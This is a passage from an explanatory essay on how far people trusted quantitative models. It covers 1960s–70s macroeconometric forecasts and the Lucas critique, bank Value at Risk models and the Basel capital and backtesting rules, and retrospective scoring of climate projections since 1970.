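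Twenty years later, Zarnowitz judged professional forecasters more favorably in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, which covered predictions of variables such as output, unemployment, prices and interest rates, made one quarter to two years ahead. In every comparison listed, the forecasters' typical errors were smaller than those of naive methods, which included "no change", "the same change as last time" and autoregressions. Zarnowitz and Braun (1992), in *Twenty-Two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*, found something similar in 86 consecutive quarterly surveys of professionals. The forecasters' average prediction was usually more accurate than those of a well-known macroeconometric model and of vector autoregressions, which predict each of several variables from the past values of all of them. Extrapolations of single variables, which were similar to Cooper's benchmark,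 were generally the least accurate.

These results are compatible with Cooper's, because Cooper removed human judgement to test the equations, whereas Zarnowitz scored forecasts that people had issued. Most professionals combined models with other methods and their own adjustments, and they were forecasting further ahead, where extrapolation does badly. For example, the Wharton model had the largest error for real GNP in Cooper's test, but two of its developers reported that its published forecasts, which included judgemental adjustments, had been more accurate over five years than those of several leading business economists.

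Businesses that bought forecasts were right, on average, to expect them to beat simple extrapolation, but the forecasts were less reliable in downturns, when businesses most needed help. Of the ten forecasts Zarnowitz had for 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, all years when real GNP fell, eight predicted growth. Even when a forecast succeeded, this was poor evidence that the equations behind it described the economy correctly. The economist Karl Brunner argued in 1973 that so much adjustment went into a good forecast that its accuracy couldn't confirm the model's theory or its policy advice.

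### The Lucas critique in numbers

Governments used the models to ask what would happen if they changed taxes or let inflation rise. In a paper that circulated from 1973 and appeared in 1976, Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago argued that the models couldn't answer such questions. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so changing policy will also change the patterns economists have estimated from past data.

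Suppose the true relationship is:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected, for instance because firms hire more when prices rise faster than the wages they agreed to pay. If people expect 2% inflation for many years, an economist who plots the data from those years will find a line such as unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, with both in percent. The economist will then tell the government that 6% inflation will reduce unemployment to 3%. The government tries it, and for a while it works. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5%, its level when inflation was the expected 2%.

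| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment predicted by the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| 6% | 4% | 4% | 6% |

In the third row, unemployment has returned to 5% but the inflation remains. To get back to 3% unemployment, the government would need 10% inflation, and still more once people expected 10%. In the last row, the government tries to bring inflation down, and both inflation and unemployment are higher than they were at the start. The old line fitted the old data perfectly, so checking it against those years would not have exposed the mistake.

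Many working models were less crude than this because they let expected inflation follow past inflation, but that helps only partly. A model that assumes people expect last year's inflation rate will predict that a jump in inflation from 2% to 6% lowers unemployment from 5% to 3% for one year. But if the government announces the jump in advance and people believe it, they will expect 6% at once and unemployment will stay at 5%.

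Diebold points out that Lucas's argument is irrelevant to forecasts that assume policy will stay the same. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017), Lucas himself accepted that macroeconometric models were well designed for short-term forecasting.

### Stagflation and the academic retreat

After the oil shock of October 1973, inflation and unemployment rose together for several years, a combination known as stagflation. The large models repeatedly predicted too little inflation, and forecasters had to rely more and more on add factors. Lucas and Thomas Sargent called the episode "econometric failure on a grand scale".

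Confidence had already begun to weaken. *The History of Macroeconometric Modeling* (Boumans and Duarte, 2019) describes a 1971 lecture at MIT in which the economist Robert Hall warned that each equation in the Fed-MIT-Penn model looked good individually, but that together they gave nonsensical results. After 1976, academics quickly lost interest in such models. The Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed* largely attributes this to Lucas's article, and calls the collaboration of the 1960s the high point of joint work on the models between academics and policymakers. Some academics turned to vector autoregressions, which need little economic theory. Others eventually built *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of households and firms from their goals and their expectations about the future.

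There is a strong case that the retreat was justified for policy advice. A government most needs a model when it is considering something new, which is when a model fitted to the old policy is least reliable. Cooper and Nelson had also weakened the defence that the equations at least forecast well.

Keynesian economists, whose theories the large models used, thought the models needed repair instead. Few of them disputed Lucas's logic, but they wanted to know how large the effect was. Rising oil prices could also explain stagflation, since they raise costs and reduce output, and modellers could add them to the existing equations. Stanley Fischer of MIT objected that the critique had triumphed "without any detailed empirical support". Lucas wrote to Fischer in 1981 that there was "a mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that Lucas's evidence consisted of examples rather than demonstrations.

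Goutsmedt and colleagues describe several attempts to test the Lucas critique. Alan Blinder of Princeton University looked for a change in how US inflation depended on its own past between 1955 and 1987, as the critique would predict if people had begun to form their expectations differently. He found no statistically significant change. Olivier Blanchard studied the Fed's abrupt turn against inflation under Paul Volcker in 1979. He took the equation linking wage inflation to unemployment from Data Resources' 1978 model and re-estimated it, adding one later year at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift, as Lucas would have expected.

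These tests partly support the case for repair, though less than the economists who ran them hoped. A few years of data can easily fail to reveal a real change. Blanchard's wage equation also dated from 1978, when its builders had already seen the worst surprises of the decade, so its stability can't show that the models of 1970 were sound. It does suggest that economists could fix an equation after a failure and have it survive the next big change in policy, so reform might have worked, though most academics gave it little chance.

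### The models that central banks kept

Large models stayed in use outside universities. The Fed used and developed the Fed-MIT-Penn model until 1995. The model began with about 65 to 70 behavioural equations and had 124 by 1985. Backhouse and Cherrier explain that small models with tidier theory couldn't supply the detailed policy analysis the Fed needed or the scenarios businesses would pay for.

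FRB/US, which replaced it in 1996, has about 380 equations. The Fed's economists built it partly in response to Lucas's critique. Users can vary how much they assume households, firms and investors know about future policy, then see how much the results change. In the toy example, they would run the 6% inflation policy twice, once with people still expecting 2% and once with people expecting 6%. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, cited the model's projections in speeches in 2012.

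Many academics seem not to have noticed that these models survived. Diebold began the 1997 paper by confirming the death of large-scale forecasting models, but later mentioned that the Fed and the International Monetary Fund were using updated ones. Boumans and Duarte report that when the Fed published the equations of FRB/US in 2014, many observers were surprised to learn that such models still existed.

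Long use doesn't prove that a model is reliable, as the habits of land-surface modellers showed, but the Fed's staff make their own judgemental forecasts and treat FRB/US's output as one input. Christopher Sims of Princeton University found in 2002 that the staff's forecasts had been slightly better than the model's. Fed economists told him that this was because the staff knew more about the current state of the economy, not because they had better foresight. This may also explain some of the professionals' advantage in Zarnowitz's comparisons. Models need upkeep as well as sensible users, and Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting found that the Bank had neglected that upkeep.

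Commercial demand for forecasts is harder to judge. Zarnowitz noted in 1992 that some large banks and industrial companies had sharply cut or even closed their economics departments, but he doubted this was because they had found they could do without forecasts. Buying a forecast from a specialist is cheaper than employing a team. His earlier paper, *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, had also found no indication that US forecasts had become less accurate or more biased over time, though it found no clear improvement either.

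### The successors after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis brought the same kind of scrutiny to the DSGE models that academics preferred. These models generally treated all households as identical and assumed that people knew every kind of shock that might occur and how likely each was. Ray Fair, one of the few academics still working on traditional large models, called that assumption "highly unrealistic".

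The forecasting record of DSGE models was also unimpressive. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Economics Failed* (2017) describes a contest in which simple autoregressions won as many comparisons with DSGE models as they lost. Cooper had found something similar for the older models in 1972. Fed economists did better with their own DSGE model, whose forecasts for 1996 to 2004 were at least as good as those of FRB/US and the Fed's staff. But they built the model after that period and acknowledged that they had benefited from later research on which models fitted the data.

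Some prominent economists then defended the old approach. Blanchard, who had become chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in 2018 that the early models "had it right" in letting theory suggest an equation and data determine its final form. Simon Wren-Lewis of the University of Oxford argued that economists would have coped better with the recession if they had maintained traditional models alongside the newer ones. His claim can't be tested. Traditional models would probably have missed the crisis too, since equations fitted to the past are poor at predicting events with few precedents. But economists might have been able to add banks and credit to them more quickly once the crisis had started, because the equations in these models did not all have to follow from a single theory.

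### Different verdicts for academics and policy institutions

Academic economists fit the trust cycle fairly well. In the 1960s they widely overtrusted the models, though some of the builders were more careful. They treated them as a sound guide to the effects of policy, although Christ had already published his results and nobody had shown that the equations would hold under a new policy. The models then failed visibly during stagflation, and trust in them fell. For predicting the effects of a large change in policy, that loss of trust was mostly warranted.

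The backlash probably went too far for ordinary forecasting. Lucas's argument didn't apply there, and forecasters who combined models with judgement continued to do better than simple extrapolation. Academics also replaced the old models with new ones that, decades later, forecast only as well as an autoregression. This conclusion is uncertain, though, because none of the contests isolates how much a model added to its user's judgement. Researchers may also have left the old models because newer work looked more interesting, without believing that the old tools were useless.

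The policy institutions don't fit the cycle of overtrust and backlash. At the Fed, two successive chairmen and several of the model's supporters doubted its forecasts before anything had gone wrong. After the failures of the 1970s, the staff kept the model, revised it, and eventually replaced it with one that directly addressed Lucas's objection. Their continued reliance on it doesn't show exactly how much they trusted it, but there is no sign that their trust collapsed.

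## Daily loss records: bank risk models before and after 2008

A bank that uses Value at Risk (VaR) can check its model every day, whereas an economic forecaster waits months to find out whether a forecast was right. The bank compares its profit or loss with the figure the model produced the evening before, so a few years of trading give hundreds of comparisons. In 2007 and 2008, some banks lost more than their VaR far more often than expected. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that the Swiss bank UBS did so on 29 days in 2007, when two or three were expected.

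### Computing a VaR

Let F(x) be the chance that tomorrow's return on a portfolio is x or lower. The 1% VaR is the return at which that chance equals 1%:

VaR = F⁻¹(0.01)

This return is normally a loss, so people usually quote it without the minus sign. Nobody knows the true F, and VaR methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

The simplest method is to rank past returns. Suppose a $100 million portfolio had these returns over 20 days, in percent:

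0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.7, −0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, −1.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.4, 0.0, 0.8, −0.3, 0.2, −2.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.6

Twenty days are too few to estimate a 1% VaR but enough for a rough 5% VaR, the loss that the portfolio should exceed on one day in 20. The worst return was −2.5% and the next worst was −1.6%, so the 5% VaR is 1.6%, or $1.6 million. If the worst return had been −25%, the VaR would still be $1.6 million, because VaR marks where the worst days begin and doesn't measure how bad they can get.

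Most banks use a version of this called *historical simulation*. A bank takes the changes in market prices on each past day, calculates how much the positions it holds tonight would gain or lose from them, and ranks the results. With 250 days of history, the 1% VaR depends on the second- or third-worst result. The bank's own past returns are a poor guide because it held different positions then.

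### The 1996 capital rules

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and can absorb losses. A committee of banking supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, sets international standards for how much capital banks need, and in 1996 it added a requirement to cover losses on traded assets. *Basel III C*, a Yale University case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), explains that many banks already had risk models, often based on a method J.P. Morgan had released in 1994. The supervisors didn't want to discourage this work by imposing unrelated rules, so they let each bank choose between a standard formula and, with its supervisor's approval, its own VaR model.

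Under the second option, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, the model had to use at least a year of data and produce a 1% VaR for a ten-day period. The bank then needed capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days. Many banks estimated the ten-day figure by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of ten. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million would get a ten-day VaR of about $32 million and need about $95 million of capital.

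That December, the Basel Committee (1996) cited estimates for several major banks' actual portfolios indicating that models would generally lead to lower capital requirements than the standard formula. The committee considered this a fair reward for spreading risks and an incentive to build sound models, but it also gave banks an incentive to build models that produced low requirements.

The multiplier of three shows that the supervisors didn't fully trust VaR. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* explains that the multiplier provided a cushion against market breaks and other rare events without requiring anyone to model them.

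### The traffic-light backtest

Supervisors also needed a way to catch bad models. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tells them to count exceptions over the most recent 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should have 2.5 on average. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

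where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For no exceptions this comes to 8.1%. Adding up the chances for five or more gives 10.8%. The same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.01 describes a model whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance of this many or more if the true rate is 1% | Chance of fewer than this if the true rate is 2% |
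|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | under 0.1% | 97.0% |

The additions are meant to raise capital to the level an accurate model would have produced. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If returns follow the normal curve, a model with that rate gives figures about 12% too low, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly offsets this. In the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the addition by showing that its model is sound and the exceptions were bad luck, but in the red zone the addition is almost automatic.

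The test is weak at separating accurate models from inaccurate ones. If five exceptions are enough to flag a model, the test will flag about 11% of accurate models each year and miss 44% of models whose true exception rate is 2%. Raising the threshold to seven would clear nearly all the accurate models but miss 76% of those with the 2% rate. The committee acknowledged that no threshold avoids both errors, which is why it used three zones.

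This limits how much trust a good result can justify. If 100 banks had accurate models and another 100 had models with a true exception rate of 2%, 89 of the accurate models and 44 of the inaccurate ones would be in the green zone after a year. A third of the green models would therefore be inaccurate. A poor result is more informative, since 56 of the 67 models with five or more exceptions would be inaccurate. Three green years in a row are much better evidence of accuracy than one, because about 71 accurate models and 8 inaccurate ones would remain.

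But that calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, and in markets bad days come in groups. Three years with few exceptions may show only that the markets were calm. The committee warned in its 1996 document that a major shift in markets could produce many exceptions in a short time, and that all VaR models are vulnerable to this because they rely on past market behaviour.

### Five American banks, before and during the crisis

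*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined daily value-at-risk (VaR) figures and trading results that five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve. Most of the records began in the early 2000s, and all ran through the financial crisis, which the paper treats as starting in June 2007.

Before the crisis, the banks' models were too cautious. Losses exceeded VaR on at most 0.4% of days, and the average VaR was roughly twice as large as it needed to be. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 10% of days, or about 7 to 25 days in a 250-day year. Yet over the whole period, four of the five banks had rates that were statistically compatible with 1%. Anyone who checked only the long-run average would have thought those four banks' models were fine, even though almost all the days when losses exceeded VaR came during the crisis.

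Early VaR estimates looked cautious partly because of how banks measured their daily results. These results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, whereas VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions. The extra income hid some trading losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee had urged banks to run a second backtest that excluded this income.

The later failures had more to do with the models' slow adjustment. The banks' models used between one and five years of market history, and on average the data were about a month out of date. When markets became volatile in 2007, quiet days from earlier years still made up most of that history. Jorion makes the same point with US share prices, whose volatility averaged only 0.7% a day from 2004 to 2006. The average VaR of the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied rose slowly until late 2008, more than a year after the banks'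 trading results had become much more volatile.

A method called GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) reacts faster. It updates a forecast of variance, the square of volatility, every day:

tomorrow's variance = b₀ + b₁ × today's variance + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

The surprise is the gap between today's return and the expected one. Suppose b₀ is 0.02, b₁ is 0.90 and b₂ is 0.08, with returns in percent, and today's variance is 1. An unexpected loss of 4% raises tomorrow's variance to 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.08 × 16 = 2.2. Volatility, its square root, rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The 1% VaR under a normal curve is 2.33 times volatility, so it rises from about 2.3% to 3.5%, then declines gradually if the following days are quiet. With historical simulation over 500 days, the same loss would add one entry near the top of the list of worst days and move the VaR by at most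 one place in the ranking.

O'Brien and Szerszen fitted a GARCH model to each bank's trading results over the previous two years and used it to forecast one day ahead.

| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis, bank's VaR | Before the crisis, GARCH | During the crisis, bank's VaR | During the crisis, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
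| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | – | – | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Bank 5's earlier record was too short for the comparison. At the other four, a short formula with no information about what the bank owned was more accurate than the bank's own model in both periods. Its exceptions also showed little sign of clustering, other than at bank 4. But during the crisis it still had two to three times as many exceptions as it should have, so a model that adjusted faster would have reduced the failure but not prevented it.

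The banks' models did better at tracking the size of the next day's profit or loss. Before the crisis, their VaR figures tracked it more closely than GARCH did at three of the four banks, and during the crisis they still did so at banks 3 and 5. This is probably because a bank's model uses its current positions, while GARCH uses only past results. The banks' models were therefore fairly good at detecting when their own trading had become riskier, but poor at estimating how large the losses could be once markets changed. At banks 2 and 4, which suffered extreme losses, neither method significantly predicted the next day's volatility.

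According to O'Brien and Szerszen, a 2002 study by Berkowitz and O'Brien had already found similar problems at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. The banks' VaR was too cautious overall, exceptions clustered after Russia's debt default in August 1998, and a simple GARCH model was at least as accurate.

### Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

Some of the largest losses came from assets that VaR models treated as almost riskless because a different model had made them look safe. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, or *tranches*. The junior tranches absorbed the first losses, so the senior ones were safe unless a large share of the borrowers defaulted together. The price and credit rating of a senior tranche depended on how likely that was.

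The usual tool was the Gaussian copula, which the quantitative analyst David X. Li applied to credit in 2000. In its simplest form, it gives each borrower i a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M stands for conditions that affect everyone, such as house prices, and Zᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cutoff, which the modeller sets to match the expected default rate. The correlation ρ determines how closely borrowers' scores move together.

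Suppose 5% of borrowers in a very large pool default on average, and a senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% do. The chance of a loss is about 1 in 270 if ρ is 0.1 and about 1 in 23 if ρ is 0.3. The average default rate is the same in both cases, so a long record of defaults close to 5% wouldn't settle which value of ρ was right. Evidence about ρ has to come from periods when many borrowers were in trouble at once.

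Rating agencies had little of that evidence. Jorion explains that they calibrated their models on years of rising house prices, when a borrower in difficulty could usually sell or refinance. This made defaults look less connected than they were, so the models underestimated the risk of loss on tranches with the top rating, AAA. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together. The normal curve made the problem worse, because it implies that simultaneous extreme events are very rare even when ρ is fairly high.

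UBS then carried the error into its VaR. It had no long price history for its AAA mortgage tranches, so it used the history of ordinary AAA corporate bonds, which had been stable. It lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007 alone. Jorion calls the substitution "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". Academics had already pointed out that portfolio credit models were very sensitive to their inputs, and that standard models couldn't explain how defaults had clustered in the past.

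### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

By January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built a huge position in credit derivatives and was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The unit pressed for approval of a new VaR model, which cut the reported figure by about half. The traders then enlarged the position, and the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

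The bank's own review, published in 2013, found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look much calmer than it was. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

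The old model had been useful as a warning in January, when it showed the unit exceeding its limit. The bank responded by replacing the model. Better statistics wouldn't have prevented that response, and the case strengthened the argument that a bank should have less freedom over a number that constrains it.

### Stressed VaR, expected shortfall and the floor

As a quick fix, the Basel Committee required banks to add *stressed VaR* by the end of 2011. A bank calculates VaR for its current positions a second time, using market data from a 12-month period of severe losses such as 2008, and holds capital against both figures. Its capital requirement therefore no longer falls very low after a few calm years. The committee also barred banks from using their own models to set capital for most securitised products, including mortgage tranches.

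A full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, followed in January 2016, with a final version in 2019. It replaces VaR in the capital calculation with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days. In the 20-day example, the worst 5% of days is a single day, so the 5% expected shortfall is that day's loss, $2.5 million. If that day's return had been −25%, expected shortfall would have been $25 million, while VaR would have stayed at $1.6 million. The new rules use the worst 2.5% of days. Under a normal curve, this gives nearly the same number as a 1% VaR, so the change matters when extreme losses are more common than the curve implies.

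Expected shortfall is a better measure in principle, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the few most extreme days. O'Brien and Szerszen tested a version designed for extreme losses. On crisis days when a bank's loss exceeded the model's VaR, the average loss was 20% to 83% larger than the model's expected shortfall for those days. Supervisors still count VaR exceptions, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on Use of the Internal Models Approach* now covers backtests of individual trading desks as well as the whole bank.

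The new rules restrict models in other ways. A desk must pass a *profit and loss attribution test*, which checks whether the risk model's daily results match those from the bank's pricing systems. A desk that fails must use the standard formula. Banks must also hold extra capital for risks with too few observed prices to model. Finally, a bank's models can't reduce its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 million and the models give $50 million, the bank must hold $72.5 million.

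Canada and Japan apply these rules, but several of the largest financial centres still don't, ten years after the Basel Committee adopted them. The European Union has postponed them twice, to January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The regulation, which the Commission adopted in June, would soften the rules until the end of 2029. Supervisors would only monitor the results of the attribution test, and banks whose requirements would rise could apply a multiplier that offsets the increase.

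In the United Kingdom, the rules on internal models are due to start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the package. The Bank of England has proposed monitoring the attribution test for three years before it affects capital. Banks can keep using their existing models until 2028, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 that had no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). It would also weaken the rules. Isda, the derivatives industry's trade body, calculated that regulators had cut the capital impact of the new model rules by 59% (Bautzer, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*, 2026). At the start of December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

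### Were the limits overdue or excessive?

Besides the crisis, another reason for the limits is that banks' models disagreed widely about the same assets. McNamara and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Basel Committee gave 15 international banks identical made-up portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the banks' models gave capital requirements ranging from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. A major cause was the length of the data history, which banks could largely choose. The models can't all have been right, and a bank could lower its requirement by choosing a method that gave a lower figure. A yearly count of exceptions would often fail to reveal this.

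Some of the disagreement is harmless, or even useful. The Basel Committee argued that if all banks used the same model, they might react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. Simple test portfolios also exaggerate the differences, because errors partly cancel out in a real bank's much larger and more varied holdings.

The banks' daily records support a stronger argument for keeping models central to the rules. At most of O'Brien and Szerszen's banks, VaR contained information about the next day's risk. A standard formula can't account for each bank's mix of positions, and it may set the same capital requirement for two portfolios when one is much riskier. Banks also have less reason to invest in a good model if its results won't affect their capital. McNamara and colleagues report that some banks already ran two models, one for their own decisions and one to satisfy supervisors.

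The attribution test is the most questionable of the new restrictions. The European Commission says several trading desks have had difficulty passing it, and the failures may not be due to faulty models. The Risk.net article *Banks welcome UK IMA eligibility test delay, but some want more* reports that US regulators have dropped one of the test's two statistics, a correlation measure.

Because of the delays, banks still use VaR to set capital, and its recent record is better than its reputation. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025), also from Risk.net, counted between 10 and 30 exceptions a quarter at about three dozen banks in the United States from late 2021 to early 2023. It concluded that some models had been "found wanting", but 34 banks with 63 trading days each would have about 21 exceptions a quarter if the models met their 1% target. The count never exceeded seven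 a quarter in the calm period before late 2021, and it was 15 in the last quarter of 2024. As a group, the models were again too cautious in quiet markets and close to their target in volatile ones. Individual banks may have done much worse, since 14 of them accounted for all 30 exceptions in the second quarter of 2022.

On balance, the floor and stressed VaR seem justified. They limit the damage from a model that is wrong or designed to give a low estimate, and they leave banks free to use VaR for daily decisions, where it has performed best. The case for penalising desks that fail the attribution test is much weaker until supervisors know what causes the failures.

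### Overtrust without a proven overcorrection

Whether people overtrusted these models depends on how they used them. In calm markets, daily VaR forecasts tended to overstate risk, and supervisors then tripled them. Banks were less justified in relying on VaR in turbulent markets after 1998, or for mortgage securities that had never been through a national fall in house prices.

Banks had no good evidence for some of their more ambitious figures. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank estimated that it needed €13,611 million of capital to cover losses from all its risks in all but one year in 5,000. No bank has data that could test such a claim, and Jorion thought the figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than its model required, and later needed a $170 billion government bailout. A careful reader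 could have identified both cases as overtrust at the time.

The models failed visibly, but the evidence doesn't show that trust in them then fell too far. Press criticism was fierce, and some critics wanted to stop using models for capital altogether. Supervisors banned them only for most securitised products, where they had done worst, and kept them elsewhere with a stressed period, a floor and, later, guidance on how banks should validate them. Most of this was a warranted correction. The attribution test may go too far, but it is only one rule, and the largest jurisdictions have postponed or weakened it. That doesn't show that they trust the models more, because British and European officials justify the changes largely by the need to keep their banks competitive with foreign ones.

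## Scored projections and opinion surveys: climate models

Unlike a bank's VaR, a projection of global warming takes decades to check, because natural swings in temperature hide the trend over shorter periods. Enough time has now passed to score projections from as far back as 1970. Pollsters have also asked Americans since 2006 how much they trust what scientists say about the environment, so there are figures from before and after the email scandal of 2009. These polls measure trust in scientists rather than in their models, but few other models have both scored projections and opinion surveys.

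### From emissions to temperature

The simplest climate models treat the Earth as a single object that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) lets less of that heat escape. Scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance a *forcing* and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling the CO₂ in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m². The Earth then warms until it again radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Feedbacks affect how much it warms. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. *Climate sensitivity* is the long-term warming from a doubling of CO₂, and the usual best estimate is about 3 °C.

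In 1972 John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office used this reasoning to project how much the world would warm by 2000. He expected CO₂ to rise by 25% and took the sensitivity to be 2.4 °C, so he projected a quarter of that, or 0.6 °C. The world warmed by between 0.51 and 0.56 °C, according to *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017).

Larger models calculate the weather as well as the energy balance. The model that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988 divided the atmosphere into more than 7,000 boxes, each covering 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude and stacked in nine layers. Such models compute the flow of air, heat and moisture between the boxes. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. They choose the settings in those formulas already knowing the past climate, so a good match to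 past temperatures proves little, as with the 1972 world model.

Modellers also can't predict from physics how much coal people will burn, so they assume one or more paths for emissions and calculate the temperature for each. The result is a *projection*, a statement of what will happen if emissions follow the assumed path. It can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or weakly to a given forcing, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed.

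### Scoring 17 projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that gave both future temperatures and the CO₂ levels used to project them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of observations were too few to judge it by. Some of the 17 projections in the main count came from the same model. Hansen's 1988 paper alone supplied three, for high (A), middle (B) and low (C) emissions.

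Hausfather and colleagues compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rates in five temperature records, from the projection's publication until 2017 or the

projection's end, whichever came first. The test was out-of-sample because it used only years after publication. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero.

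Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming. Four projected too much warming, including Hansen's scenarios A and B and a 1977 projection by the economist William Nordhaus. Three projected too little, including Hansen's scenario C.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that is no more accurate than predicting no warming scores 0. The average was 0.69, which means a typical projection's error was about 31% as large as the error from predicting no warming.

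"No change" was a fair baseline for projections made in the early 1970s, because the world seemed to have been cooling for decades and extrapolating that trend would have done even worse. For projections made from 1990 onwards, a straight line through the previous twenty years would have been a harder test. The study didn't include one, although simple extrapolation had beaten economists' equations in similar contests.

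### Allowing for the wrong emissions

Suppose a modeller in 1980 expects emissions to add 2.5 W/m² of forcing and projects 1.0 °C of warming. Emissions grow more slowly, the forcing turns out to be 1.75 W/m², and the world warms by 0.7 °C. The projection was 43% too high, but the warming per unit of forcing was 0.4 °C per W/m² in both the projection (1.0 / 2.5) and the outcome (0.7 / 1.75). The model's climate response was therefore correct, and the whole error came from the emissions forecast.

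Hausfather and colleagues made this adjustment for every projection. They multiplied the ratio by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from doubled CO₂, to express it as a temperature:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

In the example this is about 1.5 °C for both the model and the real world. It is lower than the long-term sensitivity because the oceans warm slowly.

After the adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. The table shows nine of them.

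| Projection | Skill on warming | Result | Skill after adjustment | Result after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | Consistent | 0.41 | Too strong |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | Too cool | 0.42 | Too weak |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | Consistent | 0.83 | Consistent |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 | Too warm | 0.79 | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | Consistent | 0.74 | Consistent |
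| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | Too warm | 0.81 | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | Too warm | 0.79 | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | Too cool | 0.28 | Too strong |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | Consistent | 0.86 | Consistent |

Hansen presented the 1988 projections to the US Congress, and critics have often cited them as a failure. Scenario B, which Hansen's group considered the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which an international treaty soon restricted. The model therefore responded about 21% too strongly to each unit of forcing (1.54/1.27 = 1.21). Wrong emissions explain a little over half of the excess warming. The rest probably reflects the model's sensitivity of 4.2 °C, which is high by modern standards,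 although a gap of 21% is within the margin of uncertainty.

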